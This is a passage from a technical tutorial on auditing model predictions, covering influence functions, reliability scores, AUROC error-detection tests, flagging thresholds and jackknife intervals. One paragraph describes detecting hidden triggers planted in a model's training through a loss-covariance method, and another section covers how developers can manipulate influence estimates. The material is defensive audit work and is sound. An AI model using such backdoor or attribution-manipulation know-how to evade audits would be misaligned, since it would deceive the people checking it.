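L_r is the loss on the removed case, so subtracting it pushes the model to fit that case worse. The last term is the damping, which penalises moving away from the trained parameters θ̂. Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss curve lies above its tangent at the current prediction. If ℓᵢ(y) is the loss of predicting y for case i, and f̂ᵢ is the current prediction, then

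Dᵢ(θ) = ℓᵢ(f(xᵢ)) − ℓᵢ(f̂ᵢ) − ℓᵢ′(f̂ᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − f̂ᵢ).

For half the squared error, this is ½(f(xᵢ) − f̂ᵢ)², where the model's own prediction f̂ᵢ replaces the training label as the target.

This makes a difference when training stops early. Suppose the prediction for group B was 9 when training stopped and would have reached 10 with full training. Removing the 16 and training to the end would give 8, a change of −1, which combines +1 from the extra training with −2 from the removal. With no damping, the objective above has its optimum at 9 before the removal and 6.67 after it, a change of −2.33. The influence function gives −1.75, or −2.33 with the leverage correction. The influence function therefore approximates the effect of the removal alone, which is what an auditor tracing a prediction wants to know.

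Bae and colleagues divide the difference between influence estimates and full retraining into five parts:

| Part | What changes |
|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining starts from the trained parameters instead of a random start |
| Proximity gap | Damping holds the parameters near their trained values |
| Non-convergence gap | The model's own predictions replace the labels, which removes the effect of further training |
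| Linearisation error | A first-order estimate replaces the full response |
| Solver error | An approximate solver replaces the exact inverse |

The first three parts are differences in what is being estimated, and only the last two are errors in the estimate. They measured each part by how far it moved the network's outputs on the training data. In logistic regression, all five parts were small. In the neural networks, the three gaps were larger than the two errors, usually by a factor of ten or more. Widening a network reduced the linearisation error, and more weight decay reduced every part. Heavier damping reduced both errors but widened the proximity gap. Unlike Basu and colleagues, they found no strong relationship with depth.

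On MNIST they removed random training images one at a time and computed the rank correlation between the estimated change in test loss and three alternatives:

| Network | Retraining from the original random start | Retraining from the trained parameters | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
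| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The last column matches closely because Dᵢ has a slope of zero at the current predictions, so the residual part of the Hessian vanishes and only the Gauss-Newton matrix is left. *Steering by Influence* (2026) therefore describes damped Gauss-Newton influence as the exact influence for this objective, even if training never reached a minimum. That holds for a tiny change in a case's weight, but removing the whole case still leaves a linearisation error. Other work has largely adopted this interpretation, including *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) and a review of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

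Bae and colleagues suggest using the response function instead of retraining as the standard for judging influence estimates. Each tested case takes about half as many passes through the data as the original training, and the result contains less noise. The response function is also a good standard for comparing solvers and for finding influential or mislabelled cases. But it can't validate a reliability score, because a pointwise audit is about what would happen if a developer trained on another sample, and that developer would not constrain the new model's predictions to stay close to the old one's.

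### Whether influence predicts retraining after all

The near-zero correlations in the first column may be due as much to the test as to influence functions. Bae and colleagues removed only 20 random images per network and retrained once for each. Random images usually have little effect, so noise in the retraining could hide any agreement.

Wang and colleagues dealt with both problems by removing half the data and averaging over seeds. With their ASTRA solver, the linear datamodeling score was around 0.5 in many settings, including a fully connected network on MNIST, and averaging the estimates over several trained networks often raised it to about 0.6. Influence functions therefore contain some information about retraining, but a rank correlation of 0.5 leaves many cases in the wrong order. An auditor can reasonably use such estimates to shortlist training cases for a person to inspect,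 but they are too weak to show that one particular record changed a decision.

### The missing curvature in high dimensions

Retraining noise can't explain all the errors, because influence functions also fail on some logistic regressions, which have a single solution. As in group B, the estimate is too small because it ignores the curvature lost when the case is removed. In a model without a penalty, the leverages add up to the number of parameters, d. The average leverage over n training cases is therefore d/n, so the error depends on the number of parameters per training case.

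Rubinstein and Hopkins tested their rescaled influence functions, which include the leverage correction, on data sets where this ratio varied widely. The last two columns follow from d and n alone:

| Data set | d | n | Average leverage without a penalty | Typical correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 512 | 40,000 | 0.01 | × 1.01 |
| Cats and dogs; trucks and cars | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 | × 1.27 |
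| Sound recordings | 512 | 1,600 | 0.32 | × 1.47 |
| Spam email | 3,294 | 4,137 | 0.80 | × 4.9 |
| Dogs and fish | 2,048 | 1,800 | Close to 1 | Depends on the penalty |

Their models had a mild penalty, so the actual leverages were somewhat lower. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training cases and compared the estimated changes in predictions and losses with the actual changes. The rescaled estimates were close to the actual values on nearly every data set, while the ordinary influence estimates were usually too small.

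They also prove a limit on how far the rescaled estimate for k removed cases can differ from a full Newton step. The difference is at most

k² η (1 + 2C)(ε + C g δ), provided that k ≤ 1/(2δC).

Here C is 1/(1 − h), where h is the largest leverage, and g is an upper limit on the size of any one gradient. The terms δ and ε measure how much two cases overlap in their curvature and gradients, and η measures how strongly any one case's curvature bears on the prediction. With many parameters, most pairs of cases hardly overlap, so the limit is tight, but near-duplicates overlap almost completely, so the result guarantees little for them.

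The Newton step is itself an approximation for logistic regression. Earlier guarantees for it assumed that the loss curves upwards by some minimum amount everywhere, and the resulting limits on the error could even grow with the size of the data set. Rubinstein and Hopkins need this assumption only near the end of the step. For normally distributed inputs, and with both k and d much smaller than √n, they find that the errors in the parameters grow as follows, apart from logarithmic factors:

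| Comparison | Random group of k cases | Worst group of k cases |
|---|---|---|
| Newton step and retraining | kd/n² | (k² + kd)/n² |
| Influence function and Newton step | √(kd)(k + d)/n² | (k² + d√(kd))/n² |

For a single case, the influence function's error is about d√d/n² and the Newton step's is about d/n². The parameters move by about √d/n, so the relative errors are about d/n and √d/n. The influence function's relative error, d/n, is the average leverage. With a million cases and 100 parameters it is 0.01%, which the auditor can ignore. For a worst-case group of k cases, where k is larger than the number of parameters, both errors are of order k²/n², and the theory no longer shows an advantage for the Newton step.

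All of this concerns models with a convex loss, such as a logistic regression on a network's last layer.

### Influence over many training runs

If training is random, the influence of a case is also random, and an average may not describe it well. *F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two suspect training cases. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing the second raises it by one point, but only in a tenth of runs. The average effect is the same. However, a developer who trains once will probably notice only the first, while one who trains many models and keeps the best should care more about the second.

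They define influence as the ease with which an observer could tell from the results whether the case was in the training data. If the observer wrongly reports a removal with probability α and misses a real one with probability β, the influence is

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When results vary normally between runs, μ is the average effect of the removal divided by the standard deviation between runs. In the earlier example, where the effect was a tenth of that standard deviation, μ is 0.1. An observer who accepts 5% false alarms would then detect a real removal only about 6% of the time.

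Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of runs with and without the case. The f-INE algorithm estimates it during one run, although it also trains a second model to cancel shared trends. After each pass through the data, it multiplies the gradient of the test case with the gradients of two random batches, one of which includes the suspect case. It then measures how well these products distinguish batches with the suspect case from batches without it. The algorithm thus uses variation within a run as a substitute for variation between runs. It reports the largest μ over all thresholds, which tends to overstate the influence when there are few measurements.

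Panda and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 20% of a set of MNIST images and checked how many of the mislabelled images each method ranked near the top. Their method found on average 3.8% more than influence functions, but almost the same number as a simpler method that adds up gradient products. Its main advantage was that its scores for a fine-tuned language model varied 64% less between seeds than those of the best comparable method. An auditor needs gradients from throughout training to use it, so it is unsuitable for a finished model supplied without its training history.

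In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) also study how the data affect the whole distribution of outputs over training runs. They find training examples that change this distribution drastically without necessarily changing its mean. For instance, a patient's estimated risk might average 10% with or without a particular training record, but range from 9% to 11% across random seeds with it and from 2% to 18% without it. Leave-one-out retraining would miss this effect if the results were averaged over seeds.

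They also derive influence functions as a limit of differentiating through the whole training run, without assuming a convex loss. This gives a second justification, alongside the proximal Bregman response, for using the formula on deep networks. The result describes a limit, however, so retraining tests are still the only way to see how close a particular network comes to it.

### A covariance instead of an inverse Hessian

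Bayesian influence functions replace the single trained model with a distribution over parameters, proportional to exp(−loss) as in the Laplace approximation. Giving a case more weight makes parameters that fit it badly less probable. Differentiating the expected prediction with respect to the weight gives minus the covariance between the case's loss and the prediction, so removing the case changes the expected prediction by about

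Cov(L_r(θ), f(x; θ)).

In group B the distribution is normal with mean 10 and variance 1/4. The covariance between ½(θ − 16)² and θ is −6 × 1/4 = −1.5, which equals the ordinary influence estimate.

For a network, *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) restricts the distribution to the neighbourhood of the trained parameters. The strength of this restriction plays the same role as damping. The covariance is then approximately the classical influence function with a damped Hessian, as Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) explain in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. The two can differ where the loss is far from quadratic, because the sampled parameters depend on the loss's actual shape.

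The method still needs gradients because it draws parameters by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly takes a small step down the gradient of the loss and adds random noise. It does not need second derivatives or the gradients of individual cases, since the covariance uses only loss values and predictions. A sampler that accepts or rejects random moves would need no gradients, but it would be far too slow for a large network.

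According to the 2025 paper, the method is as accurate as the best classical influence functions, and its computation grows more slowly with model size. It is most useful for a few targeted questions, which would not justify the initial computation that a curvature approximation such as EK-FAC requires. But the estimates contain sampling noise. With 1,000 independent draws, a correlation below about 0.06 is hard to distinguish from zero. Successive draws from this sampler are not independent, so the real limit is higher.

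Lyons Keenan and colleagues use the same covariance without any training data. They take the model's own answer to a new input as the label, then measure how strongly the loss on that input varies with the losses on a small set of trusted examples. A weak relationship suggests that the model reached its answer in an unusual way, such as through a hidden trigger planted in training. Scaling the covariance to a correlation worked better, because anomalous inputs tend to have more variable losses. This method could help an auditor who has the weights but not the training records.

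### When the developer has a reason to mislead

All these tests assume that the developer trained the model in good faith. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) describes realistic incentives to do otherwise and presents attacks that change the output of influence functions. The attacks succeeded on logistic regressions that used features from an image network, and on standard tabular datasets for studying fairness. The paper leaves large models to future work.

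A developer can manipulate influence estimates without any test of accuracy revealing it, because influence depends on the gradients and the Hessian at the trained weights, and models with the same predictions can differ in both. Suppose a developer writes the prediction for group B as the product of two weights, a and b. If both are √10, the prediction is 10, and with a damping of 80 the estimated effect of removing the 16 is −0.75. If a is 100 and b is 0.1, the prediction is still 10, but the estimate is −1.5. In a ReLU network, a developer can do something similar by multiplying one layer's weights by a constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant, with the biases adjusted to match.

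An outside auditor should therefore compute the gradients and the curvature from the weights and data, instead of accepting stored ones, and should choose the damping. Adding up the training gradients can also reveal withheld records. If training reached a minimum and the developer has withheld the 16 from group B's records, the remaining gradients sum to 6 instead of zero. This check can't detect the rescaled weights, and it proves little for a network whose training stopped early, since the sum would not be zero even with every record included.

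The strongest safeguard is for the auditor to train a separate copy of the model from the supplied data and code, and to compute the influences on that copy. If the influences differ from those of the developer's model by more than they vary between copies the auditor trains with different random seeds, the developer needs to explain the difference. If the model is too large to retrain, an auditor who relies on influences has to trust the developer's account of the training.

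## Testing the score and acting on it

Accurate influence estimates don't guarantee a useful reliability score. RUE could measure exactly how much each prediction would vary between training samples and still fail to identify the wrong predictions, because noise and bias also cause errors. An auditor can test how well a score detects errors on cases with known answers. This test needs no retraining unless the auditor chooses to include a small ensemble.

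### The procedure

1. Gather labelled cases that nobody used to train or tune the model, and compute the prediction and the reliability score for each.
2. Mark each prediction as right or wrong. If the model predicts a quantity, choose the largest acceptable error beforehand.
3. Compute the score's AUROC.
4. Compute the AUROC of the model's own confidence on the same cases. For a classifier, this is the highest probability that it gives to any class.
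5. If the training code and data are available, train five to ten copies with different random seeds and use their disagreement as a rival score. It should rank the errors of the audited model, not those of the copies.
6. Repeat the comparison on shifted data, such as patients from another hospital or a later year.

Suppose two wrong predictions have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right ones have scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, where a higher score means less reliable. There are six ways to pair a wrong prediction with a right one, and the wrong prediction has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

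The precision of the result depends mainly on the number of errors. With 100 errors among 1,000 cases, an AUROC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.03. With 10 errors among 100 cases, the standard error is about 0.09, which is too large to detect most of the differences between scores reported below. To compare two scores, the auditor should resample the test cases many times and measure how much the difference between the two AUROCs varies, because both scores are evaluated on the same easy and hard cases.

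Confidence is a strong baseline and takes no extra computation. If a classifier correctly gives a class a probability of 55%, predicting that class will be wrong 45% of the time, however much data the classifier has. Its confidence is low, but RUE may rate the prediction as very stable. Confidence can therefore have the higher AUROC even when RUE estimates sampling variation perfectly.

However, *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) notes that a classifier's output probabilities do not reflect the uncertainty that comes from having finite data. RUE might capture this uncertainty. The auditor can check by sorting the test cases into narrow bands of confidence and computing RUE's AUROC within each band. If the AUROC is close to 0.5 in every band, RUE adds nothing to the model's reported confidence.

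### The first test of RUE

Schulam and Saria tested RUE in 2019 on eight regression data sets, on subjects from house prices to the resistance of yacht hulls. They used a network with one hidden layer of 50 units and repeated the experiment on 20 random splits of each data set. On the larger sets they trained on only about 600 cases, because uncertainty scores matter most when data are scarce.

A network trained on squared error gives no confidence, so RUE had three other rivals:

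- the Laplace approximation
- a density estimate, which rates a prediction as unreliable if few training inputs lie nearby
- a version of RUE without the Hessian, which takes one small gradient step on each resampled data set instead of solving for the new parameters

Schulam and Saria varied the acceptable error from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the actual errors and computed an AUROC at each value. RUE did best on most data sets and at most error tolerances. It separated large errors from small ones well on the energy-efficiency data, but on the power-plant data every score's AUROC stayed below 0.56, close to guessing. An auditor can't know in advance which kind of data set a new model's data will resemble, so they still have to test the score on that model, even if it did well on average elsewhere.

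They also compared RUE with deep ensembles, though on a different measure. They turned each prediction into a normal distribution whose variance was the squared RUE score plus an estimate of the noise, then computed the negative log-likelihood of the true values. Lower is better:

| Data set | RUE | Laplace | Deep ensembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 2.54 | 4.12 | 2.39 |
| Concrete | 3.36 | 4.09 | 3.05 |
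| Energy | 2.27 | 3.66 | 1.40 |
| Robot arm | −0.34 | 0.11 | −1.19 |
| Naval propulsion | −3.33 | −2.74 | −4.17 |
| Power plant | 2.88 | 4.51 | 2.78 |
| Wine | 1.01 | 1.47 | 0.93 |
| Yacht | 3.02 | 3.88 | 1.18 |

On the wine data, the ensembles' geometric mean probability density for the true values was about 1.08 times RUE's, and on the yacht data it was more than six times RUE's. Schulam and Saria took the ensemble figures from an earlier paper, so some of the gap on the larger sets may come from their own small training samples. That can't explain the yacht result, because they trained on 90% of that small data set. Their fixed learning rate and weight penalty may have contributed, as they suggest.

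The likelihood also depends on how accurate the predictions are, so it is a poor test of the score alone. RUE without the Hessian had a likelihood within 0.06 of full RUE's on seven of the eight sets, although it was generally worse at detecting errors. The shared noise estimate probably made up most of the variance for both methods.

### Blind spots made on purpose

Madras and colleagues tested local ensembles by training models with known blind spots. In four tabular data sets, they added features that were combinations of two existing ones, so the training data couldn't determine which of these features the model should rely on. In some of the test cases, they broke the link by drawing the new features independently. Local ensembles detected these cases better than three scores based on the distance to the nearest familiar case, and adding some noise to the features made little difference.

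A harder test used photographs of celebrities. They trained a network to predict whether a face was male, using only images in which every man wore glasses and no woman did. In three similar experiments, they replaced glasses with hats, or "male" with "attractive", which is one of the labels in the data set. The networks were wrong on 1% to 6% of new images that followed the pattern and on 90% to 98% of those that broke it. Detecting the images that broke the pattern was therefore almost the same task as detecting errors:

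| Score | Male, glasses | Male, hat | Attractive, glasses | Attractive, hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own confidence | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Best of three nearest-neighbour distances | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Local ensembles, loss gradient | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Local ensembles, prediction gradient | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

The version with the loss gradient needs a label, so Madras and colleagues computed it for each possible label and took the smallest value. This minimum closely tracked the model's confidence, because the loss gradient contains the residual, which is small under the more likely label when the model is confident. The version with the prediction gradient did best on the last task but was worse than guessing on the first.

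Madras and colleagues conclude that local ensembles did best in most of the settings, but this depends on choosing the better version for each task after seeing the results. An auditor with a new model would have to choose a version beforehand. The auditor can base that choice on a representative sample of errors, if one is available, but the sample will not include errors from a blind spot nobody has noticed.

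### Deeper networks

The best evidence on larger networks comes from Nodet and George, who used Ho and HeC3 to detect misclassified photographs from CIFAR-10. They averaged the AUROC over five runs:

| Score | ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of ten networks | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| HeC3, all layers | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Ho, all layers | 0.85 | 0.75 |

On the ResNet, the two scores came close to the ensemble using one trained network and minutes of extra computation, whereas the ensemble took hours to train. The gap was wider on the transformer. Restricting the scores to the last layer lowered both, Ho more than HeC3.

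Nodet and George did not compare the score with the model's own confidence. They trained the networks on squared error, with a target of 1 for the correct class and −1 for the others, so the outputs were not probabilities. They could still have used the gap between the two largest outputs to measure confidence. Without that comparison, their results don't show whether an auditor gains anything from computing the curvature.

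Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, reach a more favourable conclusion about the last layer. They replace the network with its linear approximation around the trained parameters and fit many copies of it from random starting points. The copies disagree where the training data do not determine the prediction. On several image tasks, varying all the parameters was no better than varying only those in the last layer, and deep ensembles did best where they were computationally feasible. On film reviews classified by GPT-2, the AUROC was 0.84 for all layers and 0.82 for the last layer, a difference well within the variation between runs. The last-layer version took 0.26 hours instead of 2.55 and used 21 GB of memory instead of 71 GB.

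One possible reason for the disagreement is that Wilson and colleagues measured the variance of the predicted probabilities. For two classes, this variance is roughly [p(1 − p)]² times the variance of the log-odds. If the log-odds variance is equal, a prediction with p = 0.5 scores more than 600 times as high as one with p = 0.99. Their scores therefore depend heavily on the model's confidence, which is the same for both versions and could hide a difference between them. Nodet and George used the variance of the raw outputs, which has no such factor. An auditor restricted to the last layer should test both variances.

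### Scores that lost to confidence

Several recent studies include confidence as a baseline, but none tested RUE, Ho or HeC3. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) changed each image slightly, for instance by rotating or blurring it, and scored the model's prediction by how little it changed. Over 201 evaluations, this score was worse than confidence at detecting errors on ordinary test images in every family of models. For one group of convolutional networks, its AUROC was 0.057 lower, although it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

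They also explain why. Call the gap between the two largest raw outputs the margin. A change in the outputs can reverse the decision only if

margin ≤ √2 × (length of the change in the outputs).

If the margin is 3 and a perturbation lowers the leading output by 1 and raises the runner-up by 1, the margin shrinks to 1 and the decision stands. The original prediction already gives the margin, so perturbing the image helps only if wrong predictions move further than right ones with the same margin. On ordinary images they barely did. At a fixed margin, the size of the movement detected errors with an AUROC of 0.515.

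The inequality holds whatever causes the outputs to change, so it also applies to the perturbed models that RUE produces. An auditor who counts how many of these models reverse a decision may mostly be measuring the margin again. However, RUE moves the parameters in directions that depend on the training data, so the resulting output changes could be more informative than those from rotating an image. Computing the AUROC within bands of confidence would settle this for a given model.

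Adding a weaker signal to confidence can make error detection worse. The classifier in *ShiftGuard* (2026) was overconfident, with an average confidence of 98.1% and an accuracy of 92.4% on one set of images, but its confidence still separated correct predictions from wrong ones well. Wrong predictions also tended to lie further from the centre of their predicted class in the network's internal representation. But adding this distance to a score made from confidence and entropy lowered the AUROC from 0.923 to 0.881.

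*ViLU* (2025) reports more mixed results for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. On 13 image data sets, confidence beat some of the more complex scores but did not beat methods trained to recognise the model's errors. An auditor with many labelled errors could train such a method as a further baseline.

### When the data shift

Confidence becomes less dependable on unfamiliar data, and how much less depends on the kind of shift. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026), the AUROC of an image classifier's confidence was between 0.83 and 0.85 on photographs degraded by noise, blur, weather effects or digital distortion, and 0.82 on artistic renditions of the same kinds of object. It was only 0.55 on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs chosen because they fool image classifiers.

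The AUROC for confidence can also fall below 0.5. In *SpatialUQ* (2026), low confidence detected failures on chest X-rays with an AUROC of 0.38, while a score based on distance from the training data reached 0.78. The paper counted the quarter of cases with the largest squared errors in the predicted probabilities as failures, so the result may differ for wrong diagnoses. Kalita and Singh's perturbation score separated images altered by an attacker from unaltered ones with an AUROC of 0.83. Confidence reached only 0.37 because the attacks had made the classifier more confident. Their score also helped with noisy images, but not with other kinds of shift.

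The shifted test set should therefore resemble the change that the auditor expects. The auditor should still mark predictions as right or wrong, as well as checking whether the score flags shifted cases. Many predictions on unfamiliar data are correct, and a score that flags all of them could overwhelm the reviewers.

### Setting a threshold

The AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, but a hospital or bank has to choose one. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions and 100 are wrong. The auditor flags the 200 with the worst scores for human review, of which 60 are wrong and 140 are false alarms. Of the 800 unflagged predictions, 40 are wrong, so their error rate is 5% instead of 10%. Flagging 200 at random would catch about 20 errors and leave the rate at 10%.

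The following table adds other thresholds for the same hypothetical model. The AUROC is about 0.78.

| Flagged | Errors caught | False alarms | Error rate among the rest | Extra reviews per extra error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 25 | 7.9% | 2 |
| 100 | 40 | 60 | 6.7% | 3.3 |
| 200 | 60 | 140 | 5.0% | 5 |
| 400 | 80 | 320 | 3.3% | 10 |

The last column helps to choose how many flags to review. If correcting an error is worth seven reviews, going from 100 flags to 200 is worthwhile, but going from 200 to 400 is not. This assumes that the reviewers correct every error among the flags. If they recognise only half, each correction takes twice as many reviews, and stopping at 100 is better.

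The auditor should set the threshold on one set of labelled cases and measure the error rate on another, because the threshold that works best on one set usually does slightly worse on the next. The measured rate is still uncertain. If 40 of 800 predictions are wrong, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.5% to 6.5%.

A threshold may let more errors through on shifted data even if the score works just as well there. Suppose 300 of 1,000 predictions are now wrong, and the threshold still catches 60% of the errors and wrongly flags 16% of the correct predictions. It then flags about 290 cases, and 17% of the predictions that pass are wrong. The rise from 200 flags to 290 is a useful warning because the auditor can see it before anyone labels the new cases. Always flagging the worst 20% keeps the reviewers' workload constant but removes this warning.

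### Following up a flag

A flag shows that a prediction needs attention but not what is wrong with it. The auditor can then list the training cases that most influenced the prediction and check their labels against the original records. Relative influence, which gives less weight to cases that affect all predictions, helps show whether the training data include any comparable cases.

In group B of the four-group example, with labels 4, 8, 12 and 16, the most influential cases are the 4 and the 16. If the 16 turns out to be a typing error for 6, correcting it moves the prediction from 10 to 7.5 and lowers the RUE score from 2.24 to 1.48. Adding four more cases with the same scatter as the original ones would lower the score only to about 1.58, and would probably take much more work than checking one record.

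If all four labels are correct, the outcomes really vary. More cases would then make the group's mean more certain, but only a new feature that explains the differences could make individual outcomes more predictable. The auditor shouldn't delete the 4 and the 16 just because they are influential. Deleting them would leave the prediction at 10 and lower the score to 1.41, so the prediction would look more reliable even though it was based on half as many cases.

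### Clean the labels or collect more data

Nodet and George tested whether Ho and HeC3 can tell noisy labels from missing data. They used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, and randomly merged the original ten classes into two. They removed one original class from the training data and randomly relabeled the images of another. In one run on Fashion-MNIST, the bags were missing and all the trousers had random labels.

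They first measured how well each score picked out test images from the damaged groups. Then they continued training after repairing one of the two problems, and measured how well the score from before the repair picked out predictions that changed from wrong to right. The table shows the AUROC, averaged over five runs:

| Target | Data | Ho | HeC3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group with random labels | Fashion-MNIST | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
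| | MNIST | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Missing group | Fashion-MNIST | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| | MNIST | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Improved after cleaning labels | Fashion-MNIST | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| | MNIST | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Improved after adding data | Fashion-MNIST | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| | MNIST | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

Nodet and George label the ratio HeC3/Ho for the damaged groups but Ho/HeC3 for the retraining results. The second label is almost certainly a mistake. Inverting a ratio turns an AUROC of 0.94 into 0.06, so if the label were right, cleaning would have helped predictions with a low HeC3 relative to Ho. They state the opposite in their text, and the predictions that improved presumably came mostly from the group with random labels, where HeC3/Ho was high.

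When HeC3/Ho is used throughout, the ratio is an excellent indicator of noisy labels. It compares the errors on similar training cases with the average error, after the leverage correction. The number of similar cases largely cancels out, so the ratio can distinguish noisy labels from a shortage of similar cases.

There is weaker evidence for the other half of their advice, which is to collect data when both scores are high. Neither score detected the missing group with an AUROC above 0.80, which is unsurprising because both can miss directions that no training case covers. The ratio was also somewhat higher than usual for predictions that improved with more data. A very high ratio is therefore a good reason to check labels, but a moderately high one doesn't rule out missing data.

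The task in these experiments was easier than in practice because every label in the noisy group was random, whereas real errors are usually rarer and more scattered. The predictions that improved after cleaning were probably mostly those that the ratio had already identified, so the retraining results are not independent evidence. EK-FAC can also produce leverages above 1. Nodet and George cap them at 0.9999, which multiplies the residual by 10,000. If HeC3 is extremely high, the auditor should check whether one capped training case is responsible.

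The comparison can still be useful when the labels are correct. On Californian housing data, Nodet and George found that HeC3 ranked predictions as relatively more uncertain in dense areas with large differences in house values, while Ho did so in areas with few districts. More data would help in the sparsely covered areas, while the dense ones need features that explain why house values differ between neighbouring districts.

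If the auditor collects data, a score can also help to choose which cases to label. Madras and colleagues started with 20 labelled images, two from each class. In each round they computed local-ensemble scores for 500 unlabelled images, labelled the ten with the highest scores and retrained the network. On both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, this reduced errors faster than labelling ten random images, and the advantage grew in later rounds. They did not compare it with the natural baseline of labelling the images on which the model was least confident.

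After any repair, the auditor should repeat the test on cases that weren't used to choose the repair. Otherwise the auditor may only confirm that the model has improved on the cases the repair was chosen to fix.

### An audit of a small physics network

Dawid and colleagues applied most of these steps to networks that recognise phases of matter. They studied a chain of 12 sites with particles that hop between neighbouring sites and repel each other. The particles spread evenly along the chain when the repulsion is weak and settle into alternating full and empty sites when it is strong. Each input was a list of 924 numbers describing the state of the chain, and the label was its phase. The two networks had 720 and 1,675 parameters.

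They began with the training data. Reversing the sign of all 924 numbers leaves the physical state unchanged, so a good classifier should ignore the sign. They trained one network on mostly positive states and a few negative ones. When they plotted each training case's influence against the strength of the repulsion, the positive states formed smooth curves and the negative ones appeared as isolated points. Someone who didn't know about the sign would have found the unusual cases immediately.

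Dawid and colleagues then trained a network on equal numbers of both signs. Its high accuracy on both suggested that it had learned to ignore the sign, but the influences still formed two separate groups, and the most influential training cases always had the same sign as the test case. They say possible remedies include removing such a property from the data or training a network specifically to ignore it.

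To test for unfamiliar inputs, they shuffled the numbers in some test cases and compared local ensembles with a confidence baseline. The baseline was the loss computed as if the predicted label were correct, which is low when the network is confident. This loss rose for some shuffled cases but did not detect those with a repulsion between about 0.75 and 2 (relative to the strength of hopping). At a repulsion of 2, the network was even more confident about the shuffled case than about the normal ones around it. Every shuffled case had a clearly higher local-ensemble score than its neighbours.

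This is direct evidence that a curvature-based score can detect something that confidence misses. However, the comparison with neighbours requires knowing the repulsion for each test case. Normal cases near the phase boundary also had raised scores, so a single threshold might have caused false alarms. Dawid and colleagues did not report an AUROC, which would have measured this.

Finally, they used RUE to find where the predictions were uncertain, on chains of 12 and 14 sites. They set the threshold at 0.00005, a value that depends on their loss and damping and would mean nothing for another model:

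| | 12 sites | 14 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Repulsion at which RUE exceeded the threshold | 1 to 3.6 | 1 to 2.8 |
| Repulsion at which the network was wrong | 1 to 1.6 | 1 to 1.45 |

RUE flagged the whole range in which the network was wrong, and its values were highest there. If the test cases were evenly spaced, about a quarter of the flagged predictions were errors. The flagged range was narrower for the longer chain, as expected, because the change between phases is sharper in larger systems.

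All the errors lay just above a repulsion of 1, where Dawid and colleagues had placed the boundary between the two labels, a choice they acknowledge was partly arbitrary. The alternating pattern develops gradually in such a short chain, so some of the errors may come from where the boundary was placed. Before computing more states near the boundary, it would make sense to move it, relabel the training data and see whether the errors move with it.

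## Turning the score into an interval with stated coverage

Group B's RUE score of 2.24 is the standard deviation of the mean between training samples. Individual outcomes vary much more than their mean, so an interval built from the score is too narrow for them. If errors were normally distributed, 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the prediction would contain 90% of the values. Using 2.24 as the standard deviation gives an interval of 6.3 to 13.7, which leaves out two of the group's four labels. The calculation also doesn't give the probability that the prediction is wrong.

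### What coverage means

A method has 90% coverage if its intervals contain the true value in 90% of new cases. The target coverage is usually written 1 − α, so α is 0.1 here. Coverage is an average over cases. If 2% of a hospital's patients have a rare condition, intervals for length of stay could miss the true value for all of them and still reach 90% coverage overall by containing it for 92% of the other patients.

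The guarantees below assume exchangeable data, meaning that the training cases and the new case were equally likely to arrive in any order. This holds for independent draws from one population, but not for patients from before and after a change in treatment. The training procedure must also not depend on the order of the cases.

Suppose an auditor has nine labelled cases that the model was not trained on. The model's error on a new case is equally likely to take any rank among the ten errors, so it is the largest with probability 1/10. The prediction plus or minus the largest of the nine errors therefore contains the true value with probability 90%. This is split conformal prediction, and it works for any model, however inaccurate. With n held-out cases and no ties, its coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). But the developer can't train on the held-out cases.

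### Leave-one-out errors

A model's errors on its training cases are usually smaller than its errors on new cases, so the jackknife uses held-out errors. It trains n further models, each without one of the n training cases, and measures each model's error on the case it omitted. The interval is the full model's prediction plus or minus a high quantile of these errors, so it has the same width for every new case.

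Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, also use the n models' predictions for the new case. For each omitted case, they subtract the error from that model's prediction and add the error to it. The lower limit of the interval is the ⌊α(n + 1)⌋-th smallest of the differences, and the upper limit is the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest of the sums. With group B as the whole data set and a target of 80%, these are the smallest difference and the largest sum:

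| Omitted label | Prediction without it | Error | Prediction − error | Prediction + error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 20 |
| 8 | 10.67 | 2.67 | 8 | 13.33 |
| 12 | 9.33 | 2.67 | 6.67 | 12 |
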